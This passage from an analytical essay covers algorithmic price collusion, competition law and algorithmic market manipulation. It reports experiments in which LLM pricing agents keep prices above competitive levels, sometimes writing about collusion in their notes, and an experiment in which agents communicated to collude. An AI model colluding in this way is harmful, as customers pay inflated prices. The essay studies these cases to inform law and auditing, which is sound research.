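High prices do not prove that a system has learned to collude, because it may have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 experiment in which sellers with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than sellers that could retaliate. The threat of a price war cannot have deterred the sellers without memory or foresight. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites later work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that too little experimentation can produce apparent collusion.

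*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) explains one way pricing algorithms can reach collusive prices without being told to. The sellers it studies ignore rivals' prices and estimate demand only from their own prices and sales. In one simulated market, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses 1 unit of sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 0.6 if the rival also raises its price by 1. If the two prices happen to move together, each seller concludes that customers care less about price than they do, and it charges too much.

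In three simulations with identical settings, sellers that ignored rivals' prices ended near the competitive price in one, near the collusive price in another and somewhere in between in the third. The outcome depended on chance, because the sellers experimented less and less and never corrected their early mistakes. When they kept experimenting at a steady rate, prices settled at the competitive level. Sellers that took account of rivals' prices also reached that level and earned more than those that did not. Ignoring competitors is therefore an unreliable way to keep prices high.

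Calvano's result does not hold for learning algorithms in general, because many other learning methods end up competing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate of profit, and when both sellers used it, prices stayed close to the maximum allowed.

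Customers pay the same whether a high price comes from learned retaliation or from misjudged demand, but the two explanations bear differently on intent. A seller that has learned to retaliate keeps its price high because of how its rival would respond. The counterfactual tests described earlier would detect this, because the high prices disappear when the system is retrained with retaliation made impossible. A seller that has misjudged demand has no strategy towards its rival and could earn more by cutting its price. As with the trading system discussed earlier, either finding is weak evidence of what the owner wanted unless the owner knew of it. But an owner could deliberately choose a poor learning method, hoping that prices would drift upwards, and that choice would be evidence of intent.

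### Language models as sellers

The main practical objection to the early experiments does not apply to language models, which can set prices without separate training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 price competing products in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received recent prices and its own sales, profits and notes, then wrote a plan and set a price. The copies could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer.

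Fish and colleagues ran each version of the instructions 21 times. In both, they told the model to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. In the first, they added that it should avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. The average price under the second was 1.69.

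Models given the first version already answered correctly that undercutting usually increases sales, so the extra information did not cause the difference. Telling the model that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should make collusion harder, hardly changed the average price, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. A company could therefore raise its prices without realising it, by rewording an instruction.

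Fish and colleagues tested whether the written plans affected prices by resetting old runs to an earlier period and replacing the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by a similar amount. There were also weak signs of retaliation. Under the first instructions, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the price in the next period tended to be about 1 cent lower. Concern about price wars therefore explains part of the high prices, but probably not all of them.

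In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the profit-gain index works out at about 43 percent, so the problem had not disappeared as models improved. The effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first instructions and 29 percent with the second, which produced an average price slightly below the competitive level.

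### When high prices break down

Collusion is easier when two sellers are identical. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, running each arrangement ten times with an open model from DeepSeek. They instructed patient sellers to give the next period a weight of 0.95 and short-sighted sellers to give it no weight.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
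| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and information match the shop calculation, in which one impatient or poorly informed seller is enough to disrupt collusion. The figures for larger markets make competition look more effective than it was, because they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. According to Lee, the competitive price for four sellers is 1.33, so their average price was about 23 percent above the competitive level. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.31 for five sellers, so their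 prices were about 15 percent above it. Their prices never settled, but they did not fall to the competitive level either.

Collusion was also more robust with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price, and prices stayed 42 percent above the competitive level when only one seller could see the other's past prices. An instruction to avoid collusion reduced the patient sellers' price to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra's warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 worked less well and left some prices above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new competitor that came and went lowered them further. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but a company would have to test whether it works with its own model.

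Lee examined what happens when competitors buy their systems from different suppliers. Each market had four sellers, run by the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek with their reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. When all four sellers used the same model, the average index was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for DeepSeek and −15 percent for GPT. The GPT sellers' index was low because their average price of 2.62 was so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that they lost customers, not because they competed hard.

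Mixing the models did not reliably help. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached 92 percent, more than either model alone, while a market with one of each model averaged only 2 percent. Overall, mixed markets did not differ significantly from uniform ones. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable seller could therefore miss the one that had kept prices high.

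Lee's results are weaker evidence of retaliation than Calvano's. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to a new undercut with a price cut only about one time in five. When the market was at the monopoly price, a seller could have increased its profit by about 70 percent for one period by cutting its price to 1.50, and it had little reason to fear the response. Some sellers may have missed this opportunity. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller had started, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. But the same sellers responded to about half of all undercuts in the early periods, which may have discouraged later ones.

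The models' notes could matter in court whatever the explanation. The words "collude" or "collusion" appeared in 21 to 34 percent of the notes by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek sellers. These notes may not reflect how the model chose its price, and some may have mentioned collusion only to reject it. But an employee who had read them would find it hard to say that no one had thought of collusion.

Bichler and colleagues found that how a company sets up a model also affects its prices. Models that received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that received only a summary of their own profits and changed their pricing plan every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Checking only the model and its instructions is therefore not enough, because the deployer also decides what data the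 system receives and how often it acts, and can test the effect of both before release.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), examined profit margins at German petrol stations after they adopted pricing software. According to both Lee and Keppo and colleagues, margins rose in local markets where all the competing stations had adopted it. Margins did not rise in two-station markets where only one had. This is what one would expect if the software had learned to avoid price wars, since one station cannot do that alone. But the stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the economists had to infer it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. The study also cannot show what the software had learned.

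In later experiments, Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learner could not settle on a stable high price, which may help to explain why one adopter was not enough. Lee's mixed-market experiments suggest, however, that two stations with different software could still end up with high prices. Prices can also rise without learned retaliation. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay (2023) showing that all sellers charge more when some can change prices faster than others.

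Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu use generative AI in pricing. They also cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. That growth is weak evidence of collusion, since software can also raise markups by better estimating what customers will pay.

The experiments show that supracompetitive prices can arise without anyone asking for them, but they cannot show how often this happens. Their markets have a handful of sellers, steady costs and a fixed formula for demand. In a real market, a rival may cut its price because its costs have fallen or it has too much stock, and a system that cannot distinguish this from undercutting may find it harder to keep prices high. Managers can also change the prices, and high profits may attract new competitors. However, the experiments prevented the sellers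 from communicating, which may have made collusion harder. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

Researchers also know the competitive price in a simulated market because they wrote the demand formula. An investigator in a real market has to estimate it, and could easily mistake high costs or loyal customers for collusion. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's pricing system and test it in a simulated copy of its market. The authorities could force a rival's price down and see whether the system retaliates. The result would depend on how closely the simulated rivals resembled the real ones, since what a system learns against one competitor may not carry over to another.

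## How competition law treats prices set by algorithms

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts read as requiring an agreement between separate businesses. If an investigator found two pricing systems retaliating against each other's price cuts, that would be good evidence that customers were paying too much, but it would usually not be enough to win a case in the United States. Some cases involve people who made a deal and used software to carry it out, while in others it is doubtful whether anyone agreed to anything.

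### What counts as an agreement

To prove an agreement, a claimant must show a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", as the Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel prices. The agreement need not be written or spoken. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, so a court doesn't ask whether the prices were reasonable.

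Price-fixing is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust offences require a guilty mind, but in a price-fixing case prosecutors generally need to prove only that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement.

Competitors may lawfully charge the same high price if each decides to do so alone. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price, and the other follows because it expects to earn more that way than by starting a price war. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it does not break section 1 even if both managers understand what is happening.

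The law allows firms to coordinate prices without an agreement largely because nobody has found a workable way to forbid it. The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a seller with few rivals cannot sensibly ignore them. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

Conspirators seldom leave written proof, so claimants can rely on circumstantial evidence. But they must show more than parallel prices, and lawyers call this extra evidence a plus factor. The Third Circuit lists three main types: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of an ordinary conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two prove little when a market has only a few sellers, because all of them would like high prices and each may sensibly refuse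 to cut its price if its rivals would match the cut, as in the earlier example of the two shops.

The outcome of many antitrust cases depends on an early request to dismiss the claim. The judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they make an agreement plausible. If they do, the claimant can demand documents and technical evidence from the other side. This decision is especially important in cases about algorithms, because outsiders usually cannot see how the software works until they can demand that evidence.

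### Agreements that software carries out

The easiest case is *United States v. Topkins* (2015). David Topkins was an executive at a company that sold posters through Amazon's marketplace. In 2013 he and his competitors agreed to fix the prices of certain posters and to use pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. He wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. He pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

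The British competition authority dealt with a similar case in 2016. Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to the deal. Neither case needed new law, because people had made the agreements and used software to carry them out.

*Eturas* (2016), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned Lithuanian travel agencies that may not have known they were taking part in a coordinated limit on discounts. The agencies shared an online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3 percent limit on online discounts. The software then applied the limit automatically, though an agency could take extra steps to give a customer a larger discount. The national competition authority fined the system's owner and 30 agencies, some of which said they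 had never read the message.

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it covers looser forms of coordination. The Court held that a judge may presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew about the message and carried on using the system. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, told the authorities or regularly given bigger discounts. Because sending a message does not prove that anyone read it, a national court could infer knowledge only with other evidence, and it had to give each agency a fair chance to answer.

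American courts have used similar reasoning since *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas, and every letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court allowed a finding that the distributors had agreed among themselves, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan needed their cooperation. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the cinema chain as the hub, the distributors as the spokes, and the agreement among the distributors as the rim.

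A software supplier can also be the hub of a cartel among its customers. Under both *Eturas* and *Interstate Circuit*, whether those customers colluded depends largely on what they knew about the plan and about one another. If a supplier's optimizer learns to discourage price cuts and no customer knows it, the customers have not agreed to that strategy.

### The RealPage litigation

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, rents and occupancy, which it used to recommend rents above the competitive level. RealPage denied this. It said that customers have "100% discretion" over recommendations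 and that the software also recommends lower rents, according to *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) by the law firm Patterson Belknap.

In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the main claims to proceed, but under the rule of reason. A federal judge in Washington State took a stricter view in 2024 and allowed a *per se* claim against Yardi, another supplier of rental software. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission support the stricter view. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports their argument that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. Claims are much harder for renters to win under the rule of reason because they must show how the software affected competition in each market.

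The renters' case settled before a trial could resolve any of this. In October 2025 the Tennessee court gave preliminary approval to settlements worth $141.8 million with 26 groups of owners and managers. These groups also agreed to stop supplying non-public data for use in recommendations to competitors, and to stop using software that relies on such data. By October 2026, when the court approved the final deals, the total had reached nearly $360 million.

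The Justice Department had sued RealPage separately in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage would stop giving its software current data from competing landlords, but could still use data that was at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases. It would accept a court-approved monitor and write a compliance policy, without admitting wrongdoing.

Old data makes it harder for landlords to notice a rival's discounts. In the earlier formula for hidden price cuts, reducing the chance of detection from 100 to 10 percent raises the weight a seller must give the next period from 0.5 to about 0.91. Very patient landlords could still keep rents high, and these terms would not prevent separate systems from watching advertised rents.

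Several states are continuing their own cases. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reported in early October that a judge had refused to dismiss the suit by Illinois and other states. One landlord, LivCor, had settled with the states for $7 million. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the Tennessee judge ruled that the District of Columbia and four states could seek fines and court orders, but could not claim on behalf of residents covered by the private settlements. The District's own trial was due to start in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled that date.

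### Two hotel cases about the same software

Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about Cendyn's hotel-pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim by hotel guests in Las Vegas. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, on 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated a claim by guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The table compares the guests' allegations.

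| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory on appeal | The hotels' separate software licences, taken together, harmed competition | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Confidential data | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | The software combined the hotels' live prices and occupancy figures |
| Recommendations accepted | A similarly high share | About 90 percent |
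| Rejecting a recommendation | No allegation that hotels had to accept | Staff needed a special override, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they used it |

The trial judge in the Atlantic City case had dismissed the claim because the alleged conspiracy had no rim, meaning no agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, they could still set their own prices, and in her view the guests had not adequately alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

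Judge McKee, writing for the Third Circuit, disagreed on each point. The different purchase dates did not defeat the guests' claim, because they did not allege that the conspiracy began when the hotels bought the software. They alleged that every hotel knew that its recommendations drew on the others' confidential data and that the others knew this too. They also alleged that a Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The hotels' power to reject a recommended price did not defeat the claim either, because competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. He added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely rejected the recommended prices.

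The judge also thought it significant that the hotels owned casinos. An ordinary hotel in a market with few sellers may keep its prices up because its rivals would match any cut. A casino-hotel has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. Yet in 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The court said it could think of no explanation other than collusion.

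That seems too strong. Renting 5 percent fewer rooms at prices 25 percent higher increases room revenue by about 19 percent. In 2019 rooms brought in about 19 percent of the industry's revenue and casinos about 55 percent. The extra room revenue would therefore equal about 3.6 percent of total revenue, while a 5 percent fall in gambling would cost about 2.8 percent. Software that forecasts demand well could find such a strategy for one hotel, and general inflation also explains part of the price rise. But a hotel that raised its prices alone would probably lose more than 5 percent of its guests, because some would go to its rivals. The figures are therefore consistent with either collusion or better forecasting.

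The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using the same spreadsheet formulas. The court replied that the hotels had allegedly done more than buy the same tool, because they used software that combined their confidential information and returned prices that each hotel expected its rivals not to undercut.

Nobody has proved that Cendyn's software works this way. The Third Circuit expressly made no finding about it and declined to require the guests to explain the algorithm before they could obtain evidence. The guests will have to prove their allegations later.

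Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say the courts are arguably split, because the supplier, product and industry were the same in both cases. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the rulings "largely reconcilable". The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke theory before the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information.

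Arnold & Porter's reading is more convincing, since the Third Circuit relied on the kind of allegations that the Ninth Circuit found missing. But the software may have worked the same way in both cities, even though the guests' allegations about it differed. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026. Trial courts also remain divided. In March a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over hotel software supplied by Amadeus.

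### New laws in California and New York

Two states have passed laws about shared pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The data need not be confidential.

AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to earlier law because the claimant must still prove an agreement. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. This second rule requires no agreement between competitors and does not mention intent or knowledge. But "coerces" suggests deliberate pressure, and the statute does not define it, so a court would have to decide whether a scoring system like the one alleged in Atlantic City amounts to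 coercion.

The California law also reduces what claimants must allege at the start of a case. They must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but they need not allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that each company acted independently. This rule covers claims under the state's main antitrust statute, whether or not they involve algorithms.

New York's law deals only with housing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 15 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). It covers software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting data from two or more landlords, processing it and recommending rents or other lease terms. Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* explains that supplying such software can be illegal. A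 landlord breaks the law by using the software's recommendations to set rents "knowingly or with reckless disregard". A landlord who had good reason to suspect that the software used other landlords' data, and chose to ignore the risk, could therefore be liable even without an agreement with a competitor.

RealPage sued to block the New York law in November 2025, arguing that recommendations are lawful advice and that restricting them violates the constitutional right to free speech, according to Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). A federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction after finding RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law and is not a final ruling. New York has asked the judge to reconsider, which RealPage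 opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

If higher courts accept RealPage's argument, states may have to restrict the data that goes into pricing software rather than the recommendations it makes. The Justice Department's proposed settlement already relies mainly on such limits.

### Separate systems and no agreement

Suppose two shops buy pricing systems from different suppliers. The owners have never met, and each system sees only the other shop's public prices. Both systems are set to maximise profit. After some months, each has learned to respond to price cuts with price cuts, and both shops charge nearly as much as a monopolist would. Earlier experiments show that this can happen, at least in simulated markets.

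Section 1 probably does not apply, because the shops share no supplier that could act as a hub, and neither owner has made a commitment to the other. The new state laws would not help a claimant either. New York's covers only rents. California's requires a common algorithm, which the shops would not be using, and even if both had bought the same language model, a claimant would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

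Finding out what their systems are doing makes little difference to the owners' liability. In the haulage example, a manager who learned of the dumping and left the system running acted with guilty knowledge, because dumping is illegal whoever does it. But a person acting alone may lawfully keep prices high in response to a rival, so an owner who discovers that his system does this, and is pleased, has knowingly allowed something he could lawfully have done himself. The owners still have no agreement with each other, and evidence about either one's state of mind cannot substitute for an agreement.

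The systems have no legal personality, which weakens any argument that they themselves reached an understanding. A court that adopted Diamantis's view and treated the systems as part of the companies' minds would still have to decide whether learning to expect retaliation amounts to a commitment. The argument would be stronger if two AI agents had exchanged messages about prices, as agents did in the Andon Labs experiment, because a court could treat those messages as communications between the companies that deployed the agents.

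Other federal laws offer little more. Section 2 of the Sherman Act deals with monopolies, and two shops that share a market are not normally a monopoly. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court set aside the Commission's order against independent pricing practices in the petrol-additive industry. The court required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A company that installed ordinary software to raise its profits could argue that it had a legitimate business reason and no anticompetitive purpose. EU law has a similar gap, since it allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

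### Proposals for reform

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. Courts look for communication between competitors partly because they cannot read a manager's mind to learn how he would respond to a price cut, but they can inspect an algorithm or test how it responds.

To decide what to prohibit, Harrington would run learning systems in simulated markets and compare those that reached high prices with those that competed. If the first group shared a feature, such as punishing price cuts, researchers would run the simulations again without it to see whether prices fell. A court could then apply a ban on that feature without proof of intent.

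Such a ban would be difficult to draft. A seller that cuts its price after a rival does may be punishing the rival or competing for customers. A gradual return to high prices afterwards, as in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, is a better sign of punishment, but a real seller might also raise its price because a sale had ended.

A ban on punishment would also miss some high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed mathematically in 2024 that two systems can reach prices close to the monopoly level even if neither can make threats. In their model, one seller uses a standard learning method, and the other chooses whatever prices earn it the most against that method. Preventing systems from seeing competitors' prices isn't reliable either. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, sellers sometimes drifted towards collusive prices while ignoring their rivals.

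Another approach is to require companies to test their systems. In 2024, Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed an audit that compares what a seller earned with what it could have earned by pricing differently, given the prices its rivals charged. In the earlier example, two shops that both charge the high price for 100 days earn 1,600 each. With its rival's prices unchanged, either could have earned 2,200 by undercutting every day, which is 600 more. A shop that kept forgoing profit in this way would fail the audit. If both had charged the low price, neither could have earned more by raising its price, and both would pass.

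The audit can be done without reading a neural network or discovering what anyone wanted. A seller that charged too much because it had misjudged demand would also fail it. But the audit ignores how a rival would have responded to a price cut, so software would fail for keeping its price high in anticipation of that response, which the law allows a human manager to do. Legislators would need to justify this difference. One justification is that software can watch every price and respond within minutes, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

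Other scholars would base liability on the effect on prices. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, argues that liability should depend on whether sellers are coordinating their prices, regardless of how they communicated. Under an effects-based rule, courts would not need to look for an agreement or debate machine intent when algorithms set prices.

The main objection is that companies need to know in advance which prices are lawful. The competitive price depends on customers' demand and on rivals' costs. A shop does not know its rivals' costs, so it could not reliably obey, for example, a rule against charging more than 10 percent above the competitive price. Under that rule, a regulator that mistakenly estimated the competitive price at $100 when it was $115 would punish a shop for pricing competitively. Cautious companies might avoid useful software or refuse to raise prices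 when their costs rose.

Rules about how a system sets prices are easier to follow, because a company can test its software before using it. Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. That question has a better answer for software than for people, since a developer can retrain a system in a simulated market where rivals do not react.

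A testing duty therefore seems the most practical of these proposals, especially if a company that fails the test must first correct its system and pays a penalty only if it does not. The duty should fall mainly on software suppliers, since a small shop that buys pricing software may have neither the data nor the staff to test it.

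## Trading algorithms and market manipulation

Competition cases usually depend on whether sellers agreed with each other, while market-manipulation cases more often depend on what one trader intended. Intent matters because traders can place the same order for honest or dishonest reasons. An optimizer that trades for profit may place that order even though no person had a reason for it.

### Cancelled orders and the Coscia case

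An exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders watch it for signs of supply and demand. A spoofer places large orders that he does not want anyone to accept, waits for other traders to react and move the price, trades at the better price, and cancels the large orders.

Cancelling orders is normal. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the 2010 American law against spoofing, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders. In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple replied that spoofing differs from legitimate cancellation in what the trader wants when he places the order. Someone who places a "fill-or-kill" order wants it to trade and cancels only if it cannot trade in full at once, while a spoofer never wants the large order to trade.

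One round of trading in copper futures shows how Coscia's software worked. It offered to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price. It then placed large orders to buy at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, so that demand seemed to be rising, and sold the five contracts. Next it did the reverse, offering to buy five contracts at 32,750 while placing orders to sell 184 at slightly higher prices. Once it had bought the five, it cancelled the rest. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, the software did this tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning $1.4 million.

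| Evidence at trial | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

His average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

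These figures show what the software did, but to show what Coscia wanted, prosecutors relied on the programmer who built it for him. The programmer testified about the "decoy" instruction mentioned earlier. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had traded. When a regulator asked why only the large orders had these limits, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to three years in prison.

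If a system had learned the same three rules by optimizing for profit, prosecutors would still have the figures in the table but not the programmer's testimony. Like other logs, the figures would be much weaker evidence against an owner who had never looked at them.

### The programmer who was not convicted

Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader convicted of spoofing. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes the software's "Back-of-Book" function in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). The function kept Sarao's orders behind all others at the same price, where they were least likely to trade, and cancelled them as soon as anyone filled part of one.

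Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing. According to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019), the judge acquitted him of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between him and the trader. The jury split ten to two in his favour on the other counts, and the Justice Department dropped the case.

The CFTC did better in its civil case against Edge. In 2020 the company accepted a court order finding that it had written the function knowing what Sarao planned to do with it. Edge paid $72,600 and was barred for two years from providing programming services for trading in CFTC-regulated markets. Rosen (2020) reported that the CFTC agreed to permanently drop its charges against Thakkar himself. Because Edge settled, no trial tested the findings, and under the order (CFTC, 2020) they do not bind anyone else in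 the case.

Thakkar's software had a feature that suited spoofing unusually well, and he still avoided conviction. A supplier of a general-purpose trading optimizer would be even harder to hold responsible, because the product need not contain any such feature and the supplier may not know what a customer's copy has learned. An engineer who knows that his code serves a fraud is in a different position. Bennett's *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit* describes an April 2026 order that ended the CFTC's case against Nishad Singh, former head of engineering at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for aiding and abetting fraud, though that case did not concern a trading algorithm.

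### Athena and Knight

A trader can also manipulate a market with orders he intends to execute. Athena Capital Research, a New York firm, traded around the auction that sets closing prices on NASDAQ. When buyers outnumbered sellers before the auction, Athena would promise to sell at the closing price, then buy the shares it needed before the auction took place. It made many of those purchases in the last two seconds of the trading day, pushing up the price at which it was about to sell.

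According to the SEC (2014), the American securities regulator, Athena's trades made up over 70 percent of the volume in the affected stocks in those final seconds. Athena called the algorithm that made these trades Gravy, and its staff wrote in emails about "owning the game". The firm paid $1 million without admitting the findings. The SEC relied on a strategy that people had designed and on emails showing that they understood its effect on prices. Fill rates would not have helped its case, since Athena's orders were real.

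Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 from trades that no one intended. In late July, the firm incorrectly installed new code in its order-routing software, where a defective function had remained for years. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders triggered that function. The software no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

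The SEC (2013) charged Knight under the market access rule rather than with manipulation, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million. The rule requires brokers to have adequate risk controls, and Knight had, for example, none that compared the orders leaving its router with those that had come in. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Whether anyone read the emails matters little under a rule about controls, but it could decide a prosecution for recklessness.

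A rule of this kind suits optimizing systems well because a regulator does not have to discover why the system behaved as it did. Knight's error cost the firm nearly forty times the penalty, so the firm already had a strong financial reason to prevent another. But when a system learns a profitable form of manipulation, the firm has no such reason to stop it, and the penalty for poor controls would have to be large enough to provide one.

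### Quoine v B2C2

The fullest judicial discussion of what it means to know something through an algorithm comes from a contract dispute, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in the Singapore Court of Appeal. Nobody accused either company of market manipulation, and the judges had to decide only whether some extraordinary trades were binding.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept it liquid. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders, and over the next few days the order book emptied. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers, who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether, as unable to repay their loans. It then bought ether for them at the best price available.

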